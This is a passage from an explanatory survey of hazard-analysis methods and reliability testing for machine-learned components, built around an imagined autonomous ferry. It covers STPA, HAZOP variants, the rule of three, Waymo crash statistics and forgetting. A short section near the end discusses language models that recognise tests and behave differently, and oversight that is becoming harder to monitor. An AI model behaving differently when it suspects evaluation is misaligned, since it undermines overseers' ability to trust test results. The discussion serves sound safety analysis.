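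Analysis at the system level is close to ordinary HAZOP. The team examined the flow of data from the camera to the network and combined the guide word "no" with "action". If the robot takes no action, the current pushes it off course. One cause is a temporary loss of camera data, and one safeguard is a second guidance system that uses sound. The team also identified misclassification as a possible cause of a crash, but at this level it could not consider safeguards that depend on how developers trained the network.

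The second level covers the network's life cycle, and its sections are activities such as collecting data, labelling, choosing training settings and deployment. Some guide words get new meanings here. "Less" used to mean too little water or additive in a chemical plant, and now means too little data. "Part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. Qi and colleagues also add new words for the two levels that deal with the network:

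| Guide word | Meaning in HILLS |
|---|---|
| Wrong | A setting or data value is wrong |
| Invalid | A value or data flow is invalid, and may conflict with other components |
| Incomplete | A data value is incomplete |
| Perturbed | An outside attacker has altered the data |
| Incapable | Nobody can label part of the data |

"Wrong label", for example, is caused by human error and leads to low prediction accuracy. The safeguards are checking the labels and setting a minimum reliability for critical objects. Qi and colleagues call low accuracy a latent hazard, because it can do harm only through the robot's hardware. "Incapable" would be a useful prompt for the ferry, because some photographs will show a dark smudge at dusk that could be a kayak or a log. If the labellers discard these, the network never trains on the hardest cases.

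The third level goes inside the network. If the network has up to five layers, the team examines each layer as a separate section. In a larger network, the team groups layers into blocks such as feature extraction and object detection. The entries at this level are much less specific. For example, the entry for "imprecise extracting" lists too few layers as the cause and more layers as the remedy. An engineer could have written this without seeing the robot's network, and it doesn't describe what that network learned. Qi and colleagues expect safeguards to be easier at the higher levels, and allow a team to skip the inner level if it has already dealt with all the hazards.

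Qi and colleagues connect the levels in two ways. First, if the same guide word appears on two levels, as in "no action" and "no localisation", the team checks whether one causes the other. This works only if the experts happen to choose the same word on both levels. Second, they use a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes, threats and safeguards by conditional probabilities. They used illustrative probabilities and left the network's practical use as an open problem.

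### An unsafe command from the ferry's braking rule

The life-cycle level of HILLS starts from an activity and works towards the harm. STPA can reach the same training errors from the other end, starting with the harm. On the ferry, the loss is a death or injury, and the hazard is that the ferry is moving with a kayak inside its stopping distance. A brake command could be unsafe because it is missing, or because it comes when no obstacle is there and throws standing passengers to the deck. This example follows another unsafe control action: *the braking rule commands the brake too late when a kayak is approaching from ahead.*

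"Too late" needs a number. With invented figures, the ferry needs 7 metres and 3.5 seconds to stop from 4 m/s. A kayak approaching at 1.5 m/s covers 5.25 metres in that time. If the camera system and the brake together take half a second to respond, the gap shrinks by another 2.75 metres. The command is therefore too late once the kayak is within

7 + 5.25 + 2.75 = 15 metres.

Next, the analyst looks for reasons why a trained rule would brake later than this, such as the scoring. Suppose the developers deducted 1 point for each second of delay and 1,000 points for a collision. Braking early delays the ferry by four seconds and loses 4 points. Braking late avoids the delay but causes a collision in 1 encounter out of 1,000, so it loses 1 point on average. Training will therefore favour braking late, even though the developers thought a 1,000-point penalty was severe.

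Another possible reason is the simulator. If every simulated kayak kept a straight course and a steady speed, it may always have cleared the bow in time, so late braking never caused a collision. Real tourists stop to take photographs or turn towards the ferry for a better look. Raising the collision penalty would not help in this case, because the penalty is never applied if no collision occurs in training.

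The resulting requirement covers both the ferry and its training. At 4 m/s, the braking rule must command full braking before an approaching kayak is within 15 metres. In training, the penalty for letting a kayak get closer than that must be larger than the penalty for the delay it avoids, and some simulated kayaks must stop, turn and drift.

A reviewer can test the distance without reading the model's weights. After retraining, the reviewer has to repeat the test and look for causes again, but the unsafe command and the 15-metre distance still apply as long as the ferry, its speed and the kayaks stay the same.

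### Dividing the mission when nobody can divide the network

Guessing at causes is not enough for a trained controller with a more complicated task. RL-STPA, the method of Senczyszyn and colleagues, replaces much of the reasoning in STPA's later steps with experiments. It is applied to policies, the rules that reinforcement learning produces for choosing an action from what the system observes. A policy has no parts that an analyst can examine separately, so Senczyszyn and colleagues divide the mission into phases. The developers train the policy on the whole task, then test it one phase at a time.

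Their example is a simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest. It has to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. They divided the flight into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, trained the policy on the whole flight for 20 million steps, and reported results for obstacle avoidance. The drone started at a fixed distance from a tree and had to reach a point on the far side. They then added wind:

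| Wind speed | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The drone succeeded in 90 per cent of runs with three trees and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues examined the flight paths and attributed most failures to one unsafe control action, an avoidance manoeuvre of the wrong strength. In wind, the manoeuvre was sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong.

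They used the results to limit operation to winds of up to 4.5 m/s and obstacles like those in training. They also changed the training, adding a stage of 3 million steps for each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. The analysis would then start again with the retrained drone and continue until it met the safety criteria. They do not report how the retrained drone performed, so the study shows that the method can find weaknesses but not that it removes them.

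The operating limit also looks generous. The drone failed in 5 per cent of runs at 4.5 m/s, and even without wind it came within 0.25 metres of the tree, which Senczyszyn and colleagues had listed as a hazard. With only 20 runs per scenario, though, one failure changes the failure rate by five percentage points. The close passes are still a good argument for the method, because someone who looked only at the 100 per cent success rate without wind would have missed them.

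Experts still have to choose the phases. They can match failures with conditions such as wind, but may not learn what in the network causes them. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss rare cases, and that a real forest may cause failures that the simulator does not.

### Searching for the hazard boundary

Experts choose which winds and trees to try, and they may choose badly. Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, use a computer search to select the conditions instead. They argue that fault trees and HAZOP alone cannot cover all the ways an opaque component can interact with the rest of a system.

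A hazard boundary separates safe combinations of surroundings and component behaviour from unsafe ones, so the same error can be harmless in some surroundings and dangerous in others. Suppose the ferry's camera system loses an approaching kayak for two seconds. The gap closes at 5.5 m/s, so the kayak gets 11 metres nearer. If it was 40 metres away, it is still at 29 when the camera system finds it again, and the ferry can stop, but if it was 20 metres away, it is now at 9, well inside the 15-metre limit.

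Sharifi and colleagues looked for such a boundary in Pylot, an open-source driving system, using a traffic simulator. The car was required to stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle in front. Their search program made up the output of Pylot's obstacle detector rather than testing the detector itself, inventing up to two obstacles per run, each described by 11 numbers. It also varied seven features of the scenario, such as the weather and the density of pedestrians, so each combination had 29 numbers.

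The same combination may be safe in one run and unsafe in the next, partly because the simulated pedestrians move at random. Sharifi and colleagues therefore call a region unsafe if more than a chosen share of its combinations, here 10 per cent, break the requirement. The program estimates this share from the simulations it has already run nearby and calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval. The score is the distance from the threshold to the farther end of the interval, divided by 0.9 to keep it between 0 and 1. If 8 of 50 nearby runs were unsafe, the interval would be about 8 to 29 per cent. The farther end is 19 percentage points from the threshold, so the score would be about 0.21. A lower score means there is better evidence that the region is near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

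The program keeps one population of scenarios and another of detector outputs. It pairs members of the two, simulates the pairs, and gives each member the score of its best pair. It then breeds new scenarios and new outputs from the members with the best scores. Sharifi and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary genetic algorithm, which breeds whole combinations, and with random search. They ran each method ten times, with about 1,300 simulations per run. A simulation took around five minutes, and the whole experiment took more than 75 days of computing.

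The table gives the average number of distinct combinations each method found near the boundary, using the loosest of the three definitions of "distinct" in the main results.

| Highest score allowed | Random search | Genetic algorithm | Two populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 37.2 | 39.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 166.8 |
| 0.20 | 19.0 | 94.1 | 315.4 |

The new method found far more combinations than the genetic algorithm at the looser limits, about as many at 0.05, and none at 0.03. Sharifi and colleagues consider the 12 combinations that the genetic algorithm found too few, and too concentrated in one area, to be useful for monitoring.

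Inventing the detector's output helps when a system keeps changing. Sharifi and colleagues point out that a boundary found for one network becomes invalid when developers retrain that network. Their own boundary covers whatever the detector might report, so developers can also use it to monitor later versions of the detector. Developers would presumably have to search again if they changed the planning software, which determines how the car responds to a wrong report. The method also doesn't account for how often a real detector makes each error, and some of the invented errors may never occur. So far, the evidence comes from one driving system, one simulator and one safety requirement.

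### Hazards between people and machines

Two studies from 2026 found many hazards without looking inside any network. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed a two-armed robot that holds patients in position for a breast X-ray. It is meant for people with little upper-body strength, whom staff cannot hold during the exposure because of the radiation. Clinicians, engineers and patient representatives helped draw up the procedure. The team then examined each step with SHARD, a HAZOP-like method for computer systems that uses the guide words omission, commission, early, late and value. They used STPA to look for unsafe actions by the radiographer and the patient.

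Many of the hazards involved no broken component. A radiographer might approve a posture before the patient had settled, or a patient might move before the arms had returned to rest. One new requirement keeps the X-ray locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed. The team tightened all 19 original requirements and added eight. Of these 27 changes, 13 came from SHARD alone, seven from STPA alone and seven from both. The team had limited STPA to human actions, so SHARD's higher count doesn't show that it is the better method. The analysis also relied on a model of the procedure, because no clinic uses the robot yet.

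Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company where a general-purpose model writes code. They did not use fault trees, FMEA or HAZOP, which they judged poorly suited to hazards that build up gradually or arise from interactions between components. One unsafe control action they found resembles the ferry's late braking. The safety team orders a running copy of the model to stop, but only after it has produced harmful output, because a warning waited in a queue or approval took too long.

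Another of their methods, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, examines how ordinary variations in everyday work can combine to create danger. They found with it that replacing the model can change its behaviour overnight while the monitoring is still set up for the old model. The ferry could have the same problem after retraining if the shore operator had learned to expect the old version's mistakes.

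STPA needed almost no changes for this analysis. But Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and have not confirmed that any of the hazards they identified occur in practice. They also expect other analysts would draw different control structures from the same documents and find different hazards.

### Why teams find the methods hard to use

For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic interviewed eight people for half an hour each, including the safety lead of a large driverless-car company, several consultants and a professor. All eight thought considering hazards was important, but only one described a formal process that their company used and tracked.

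Some of the reasons had little to do with AI. Outside regulated industries, companies had few incentives to analyse hazards, and some avoided looking for them because a written record could make the company culpable later. Teams tracked hazards in spreadsheets and updated them by hand. One participant designed a new method and tried it at a company, which liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for its schedule.

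Other reasons were specific to learned components. Analysts who didn't understand an algorithm's inner workings struggled to break the system into parts, a difficulty that also arises with fault trees. Participants also found it hard to imagine and test every unusual case for a probabilistic model. Development moved so fast that, by one account, a team had to start again as soon as it finished a review. In small companies, the analysis often covered only the model, not the product around it.

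Martelaro and colleagues approached 37 people, mostly through personal contacts, to get these eight interviews. They suspect that fear of liability kept some people from taking part. The participants probably care more about hazards than most developers do. Eight interviews can show that these obstacles exist, but not how common they are.

### How much of the old methods carries over

One view is that putting a learned system in control changes the causes of accidents but not the accidents themselves, so most existing qualitative methods should still work. The ferry can hit a kayak or run into the quay whether a captain or a network is in charge. McDermid and colleagues take a moderate version of this position, arguing that established principles still hold, such as the search for single points of failure, but that engineers have to supplement the methods. Qi and colleagues write instead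 that the new character of machine learning makes conventional HAZOP obsolete. The two papers may disagree less than this suggests, since Philippa Ryan Conmy co-wrote both and Qi and colleagues' own method, HILLS, keeps most of HAZOP.

The ferry example mostly supports McDermid and colleagues. The loss, the hazard, the unsafe command and the 15 metres would have been the same for a handwritten braking rule. Only the search for causes had to change, from reading the rule to examining the scoring and the simulator. McDermid and colleagues propose a similar division for autonomous systems in general. They use a modified HAZOP to look for errors in the system's picture of its surroundings, taking account of both the sensors and the learned models, and a separate analysis to look for decisions that would be bad even if that picture were perfect.

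The claim that the accidents stay the same has exceptions. McDermid and colleagues note that autonomy can introduce new hazards and that familiar failures, such as a loss of propulsion, become harder to manage without people on board.

New methods are most useful for finding triggering conditions. A HAZOP team can write "camera system misses kayak" in its table within minutes, but it may never think of the combination of sun, hull and water that causes the miss. To find such combinations, developers need experiments like those of Senczyszyn and colleagues, or an automated search. Both require someone to first define what counts as unsafe, using the older methods.

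### Evidence that any method finds more of the real hazards

The best evidence would be a comparison with accidents or near misses that happened later. The closest evidence concerns conventional software. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a pilot study in which two Google engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of an online service. They found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but they made that judgement after the incidents, when it is easier to see which defects mattered. Mylius also concludes from his own analysis that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, but he did not test the two side by side.

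The evidence is weaker for learned components. Sharifi and colleagues measured their search against other search programs in repeated trials, but they did not compare it with a team of experts, and they counted combinations near a boundary in a simulator. Qi and colleagues did not compare HILLS with ordinary HAZOP on the same robot. Senczyszyn and colleagues found real weaknesses in a simulated drone, but a developer might have found most of them by simply testing it in wind.

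A fair test would give the same system to several teams for each method, because two teams using the same method can produce different lists of hazards. Once the system was in service, researchers would check each list against the hazards that appeared. None of these studies did this, and it would be hard to do with a learned component, since the developers would probably retrain it before enough hazards had appeared.

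## How much testing can show about an opaque system

The ferry's fault tree needs a figure for how often the camera system misses a kayak. No records of similar networks exist, so the developers have to estimate it by testing. The National Academies explain that mathematical proofs about networks do not scale to large ones, so verification depends on tests that cover the operational design domain, estimate error rates and show when a network has learned the wrong cue, such as the snow behind the bear.

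### Why a fixed fault has a failure rate

Software does not wear out as brakes do. If the camera system misses a dark kayak against a low sun, it will miss it again whenever it receives the same image, and the fault has been there since training ended. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that software is, in this sense, either correct or incorrect. The randomness in its failures comes from its surroundings, which supply changing inputs, some of which trigger the fault.

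If each input independently has probability p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose one kayak in 1,000 arrives in the bad light, where the system misses it. Over 500 encounters, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent.

This p depends on both the ferry and the canal. In October, when the sun is low for more of the day, the bad light might affect three kayaks in 1,000, and the miss rate would triple with no change to the weights. Past frequency therefore predicts future frequency only while both the software and the conditions stay similar. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observe that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure for one environment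 into a figure for another.

Engineers can shorten brake testing by overloading the brake, because one that holds under twice the normal force will also hold under the normal force. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than when some identifiable stress gets too high. A camera system that finds kayaks in thick fog may still miss one on a clear evening.

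### The rule of three

Suppose the ferry meets n kayaks and detects them all. Its miss rate could still be above zero, because a system with a small miss rate often gets through n encounters by luck. The usual approach is to find the rate at which such luck would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

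p ≈ 3/n.

After n failure-free trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, there would have been less than a 5 per cent chance of completing n trials without a failure.

To support the miss rate of 1 in 1,000 in the ferry's fault tree, the developers need about 3,000 encounters without a miss, which takes 150 days at 20 kayaks a day. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of encounters, so they would then need 4,700 encounters. The ferry's true miss rate also has to be well below 1 in 1,000 for it to have a good chance of passing. At exactly 1 in 1,000, it would get through 3,000 encounters without a miss only 5 per cent of the time, compared with about 74 per cent at 1 in 10,000.

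The trials have to be independent and resemble real use, and someone has to notice every failure. Three thousand video frames of one kayak count as roughly one trial. If the system fails to detect a kayak that passes safely behind the ferry, the failure may never be recorded unless a second sensor or a person also detects the kayak.

### Road deaths and flight hours

In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their rate was no higher. By the rule of three, the distance is 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it.

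That is the easy case because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent would require observing 96 deaths. This would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same hundred cars. Safer cars would have to drive even further because their failures are rarer.

Testers can measure injury rates in a reasonable time, unlike death rates. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, fewer than 4 million failure-free miles are enough, and the hundred cars could cover them in about two months. The practical requirement is higher because real cars will have some injury crashes.

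In aviation the gap is far wider. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft or 340 years for a thousand. Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for a stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. The first failure would take over a million years on average to appear with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

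The requirement is quite reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note that for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, it means about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They conclude that developers might well build software this reliable, but would not know it until the software had been used a great deal.

### Attempts to get by with less testing

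Developers can test a system, fix each fault they find, and use the growing intervals between failures to predict the reliability of the latest version. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system in which almost twelve times as much testing raised the estimated mean time to the next failure less than fourfold. The gains shrink because the large faults show up early, leaving the small ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

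Butler and Finelli tried the extrapolation on a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would make the program reliable enough for their aviation target, but finding the last of these faults would take around 340,000 years.

Another idea is redundancy. If two camera networks each miss one kayak in 1,000 and fail independently, both will miss the same kayak only once in a million. But a dark kayak in glare is hard for both to detect, especially if they trained on the same photographs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson (who later co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*) with 27 separately written versions of one program. Over a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. A second network may still help a lot, but to show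 that the pair misses only one kayak in a million, the developers have to test the pair on 3 million kayaks.

The calculations are less discouraging for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli worked out the average test time for the same aviation target, assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second:

| How often the system receives an input | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
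| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 31.7 years |
| Once a day | 1.32 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

They consider the lower rows optimistic because slow systems usually take longer to process an input and someone must also check each answer. The ferry's camera system belongs near the top of the table and an emergency stop near the bottom. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

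Designers can also build a system so that no single program has to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that capped the reliability claimed for safety-critical software at one failure in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability the system needed. About 30,000 failure-free demands would support a claim at that limit.

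### What prior evidence adds

Developers usually know more about a system than its test results. Bayesian statistics can take this into account by starting with a prior belief about the failure rate and revising it as results come in. For software that has run for a time t₀ without failure, Littlewood and Strigini derive the probability that it will run for a further time t:

R(t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

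Here a and b describe the prior belief. An observer with no prior knowledge sets a = 1 and b = 0, which reduces the formula to t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the software has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. The same choice reproduces the rule of three, which gives 3/t₀ as the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

If a stays at 1, b acts like a number of failure-free hours that the observer assumes for the software before testing starts. After t₀ hours of testing without a failure, the software has an even chance of running for another b + t₀ hours without one. To get a million hours from only 1,000 hours of testing, the observer has to assume the other 999,000. The method is sound, but nearly all of the answer here comes from the prior, which the developers have to justify.

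Experts can at least state how much they doubt a claim about a system's dependability. Because some uncertainty is unavoidable, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue for treating confidence in such claims formally. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent sure that the camera system misses at most one kayak in 10,000. The most cautious assumption about the remaining 1 per cent is that the system would miss every kayak. The overall probability of a miss is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1 in 100. This is about 100 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the expert's 1 per cent doubt.

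The thesis *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* starts instead from the probability that a program has no faults. This approach has some appeal for a short program that engineers have checked exhaustively, although the thesis calls some of its results very conservative. It suits the camera system poorly, because the National Academies say that learned perception systems will never be perfect.

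### What an update costs

Suppose a company's cars have driven 275 million miles without a death, just enough to show that their death rate is no higher than the human one. The company then releases a new version, which drives 10 million miles, also without a death. If only the newest version's miles count, the bound is

3 / 10,000,000 = 30 deaths per 100 million miles,

about 27 times the human rate. The new version may well be safer than the old one. The bound has risen because the evidence has shrunk.

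Discarding 275 million miles of testing is often wasteful. The old miles still count in full if the new version would have done exactly the same thing on all of them and conditions have not changed. Developers can check part of this by replaying recorded sensor data through the new version. The old result stands wherever the two versions' outputs match. The recording is less useful where the outputs differ, because it shows how other drivers responded to the old version. For example, if the new version brakes earlier, developers can't tell from the recording how the driver behind would have reacted.

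Evidence about an unchanged part can also remain valid if the part still receives the same kinds of input. The record of the ferry's brake still applies after a new camera network is installed, unless the new network triggers the brake ten times as often. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend keeping the interactions between parts simple, for instance by putting separate functions on separate hardware.

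The small size of a change is a weak reason to keep relying on old evidence. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much this could reduce reliability. They see no way to become confident in the fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure arising from it. In some large systems, after a long history of fixes, the next one was as likely to do harm as good. They add that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. Retraining makes the comparison harder because it can change weights throughout a network.

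A record of harmless updates is some evidence that the next one will be harmless. Littlewood and Strigini give (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the probability that a method that has succeeded n times out of n will succeed next time, if the observer has no prior knowledge and the attempts are independent. By this formula, after eight harmless updates, the ninth has a 90 per cent chance of being harmless.

That leaves a 10 per cent doubt about whether the update was harmless, which is enough to push the expected death rate above the human rate again. In the same Bayesian model, the expected rate after m failure-free miles is 1/m. If the update was harmless, all 285 million miles count and the expected rate is 0.35 deaths per 100 million miles. If it was not, a cautious reviewer counts only the 10 million new miles, which gives 10 per 100 million. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 10, or about 1.3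 per 100 million, and about three quarters of it comes from the doubt about the update.

### Waymo's crash record

The largest body of driving evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company compares how many crashes they had, regardless of fault, with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

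| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The first row means 841 fewer injury crashes. Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require. The human figures come from police records and estimates of miles driven, and cover passenger vehicles on the kinds of road where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts these figures for where its cars drive in each city, since some streets are more dangerous than others.

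The human injury rate also includes an adjustment for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Waymo acknowledges that this national estimate may not fit its cities and that no comparison is perfect. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's cars would still have 74 per cent fewer injury crashes. The benefit varies by type of crash, from 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections to 48 per cent fewer rear-end crashes.

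TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for the robotaxis and 4.06 for human drivers.

Waymo's total is now close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but this does not settle the question of deaths, because the calculation requires a record with no deaths and a system that stays the same throughout. Waymo's miles come from a succession of software versions, so the 82 per cent reduction is an average over all of them, and a bad new version could go unnoticed. Suppose the latest version had driven 10 million of the miles with an injury crash rate five times the average, almost as bad as a human driver's. Its excess crashes would have lowered the overall reduction only from about 85 per cent to 82.

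Pooling is less of a problem than this suggests, because most of the miles are recent. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* covered 56.7 million miles through January 2025, so almost four fifths of the present total came in the 17 months after that. Waymo (2026) also reported the same 82 per cent reduction for the 220 million miles driven through March. If the human benchmark stayed about the same, the reduction over the roughly 50 million miles from April to June must have been between about 80 and 85 per cent, allowing for rounding. That is good evidence against a sharp recent decline in the safety of the fleet as a whole.

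Even a single version can produce useful statistics on injuries. In 10 million miles, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes, and a version that matched Waymo's average would be expected to have seven, so a breakdown of crashes by version would reveal one as bad as a human driver. The same breakdown would put only a very loose bound on the death rate. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would have to run one unchanged version for about 16 months to collect 275 million miles. The company calls the data "retrospective validation" and uses its safety case to judge whether the system is ready.

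### Choosing the scenarios

Ordinary driving is an inefficient test because most of it is uneventful. In scenario testing, developers pick difficult situations, test each one many times, and weight the results by how often the situation occurs.

Suppose that 5 in every 100,000 of the ferry's encounters are with kayaks crossing the bow at dusk. The developers stage 1,000 such crossings, with variations, and the camera system detects every kayak. By the rule of three, the system misses at most 0.3 per cent of kayaks in these crossings. Dusk crossings therefore contribute at most 0.00005 × 0.003, or 0.15 misses per million encounters. The developers would need 20 million random encounters to get an equally tight bound.

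The saving depends on the figure of 5 in 100,000, which somebody has to measure and which will change if a kayak club starts evening trips. It also applies only to dusk crossings. The calculation leaves out the child on the inflatable flamingo until someone adds a scenario for it, so ordinary operation is still the only way to test for situations the developers did not think of.

### Simulators and the gap to reality

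A simulator can run a million dusk crossings without endangering anyone, but its results can mislead. The National Academies use the term "sim-to-real shift" for the mismatch that arises when developers train a system on simulated data and then use it in the world. The same mismatch affects testing, since a camera system may find every simulated kayak only because the simulated water is smoother than real water.

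The rule of three also limits what simulation can prove. Suppose the camera system detects all of 3 million simulated kayaks, which gives a bound of one miss in a million. The developers then recreate 300 real encounters in the simulator, and the real and simulated results agree each time. The results could still disagree in up to 1 in 100 encounters. The system can miss a real kayak only if it would also miss the simulated copy or if the two results disagree. The bound for the canal is therefore the sum of the two bounds, about 1 in 100, which the 300 real encounters would have given without a simulator.

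To claim more, developers have to measure how the simulator differs from the canal, using something more informative than "detected" or "missed", such as the distance at which the system first reports a kayak. Suppose this is 60 metres in the simulator and 48 metres on the canal. They could then subtract 12 metres from every simulated result and check whether the system still reports the kayak well before the 15-metre limit for braking. This works if the gap is about the same in all conditions. If the gap is 12 metres at noon and 50 at dusk, the correction is too small at dusk, when it matters most, so the developers need real measurements then as well.

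Even without a reliable correction, developers can use a simulator to find failures with little effort. If the camera system misses a simulated kayak, they can stage the same situation on the canal and check whether it also misses a real one.

### When a model may recognise the test

All of these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. An advanced language model can reason about its situation, so it might recognise a test and behave differently. Monitoring systems commonly read the text a model uses to plan its actions, and developers can look there for signs of this. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, judging by the institute's tests of models before release.

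A model may behave the same whether or not it suspects a test, but if it doesn't, its test results show less about how it behaves elsewhere. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, and in 900 of them it considers that it may be under test. If this affects its behaviour, only the other 100 tests show how it behaves when it does not consider this. The upper bound on its failure rate in those situations is then 3 per cent (3/100) instead of 0.3 per cent (3/1,000).

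More tests of the same kind would tighten the bound slowly, since only one in ten would count. Developers would do better to make the tests harder to tell from real use, or to examine real use itself. The ferry's camera network can also respond differently to simulated water, even though it does not reason about whether it is being tested, so its developers have the same difficulty applying test results to the canal.

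## Why approval does not carry over when a system keeps learning

An inspector who approved the ferry in May approved the weights it had in May. The argument for checking it again after it has learned something has four steps:

1. The evidence behind an approval concerns one version of the system.
2. Learning produces another version.
3. If the system is opaque, nobody can tell from the changed weights how far its behaviour has changed.
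4. The developers therefore have to renew the evidence.

The engineer Alan Winfield made an early form of this argument in a 2017 blog post. He wrote that safety assurance assumes a certified system will never change, which is why aircraft autopilots don't learn. A learning system changes its behaviour by definition, so "any certification is rendered invalid after the system has learned". *Verification challenges of autonomous systems*, a blog post from Foretellix, which makes software for testing driverless cars, likewise observes that a car that learns on the road is no longer the car that engineers verified in the factory.

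Winfield's second step is not enough to support the conclusion, because machines change all the time without losing their approval. If the ferry's owner replaces the seat cushions, nobody repeats the brake test. A change to the one-weight braking rule is almost as easy to judge, because a reviewer can calculate the new braking distance. But after the developers retrain the camera system, the reviewer has several million small differences and no way to calculate from them how many kayaks the system will miss. The argument therefore depends on opacity as well as learning. Winfield discusses the two as separate problems, as does *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022), which lists both among the features that make it hard for an injured person to prove what went wrong.

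Old test results can still provide some evidence after an update, so "invalid" is also too strong. How much evidence they provide depends on how learning can change behaviour that reviewers have already checked.

### Forgetting earlier skills

Training lowers the loss only on the current examples, so it can worsen the system's behaviour in situations those examples don't include, even ones it used to handle well.

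The one-weight rule can forget in this way. Suppose w is 0.07 and every winter example shows a barge passing 45 metres ahead, for which the captain sees no need to brake. At 4 m/s, the rule agrees with the captain only if 4 − 45w is zero or less, so training raises w to about 0.09. In spring, the ferry no longer brakes for a kayak at 50 metres, although no winter example included a kayak.

The effect can be drastic in large networks. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (Garg, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot's arms. In simulation, its success rate on ten tasks fell from 90.8 per cent to 16.6 per cent after further training on demonstrations of new tasks alone. *H2C* (2025) reports forgetting in a model that predicts where vehicles will go. The model's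 miss rate on its first task reached 50.4 per cent after it had learned two more.

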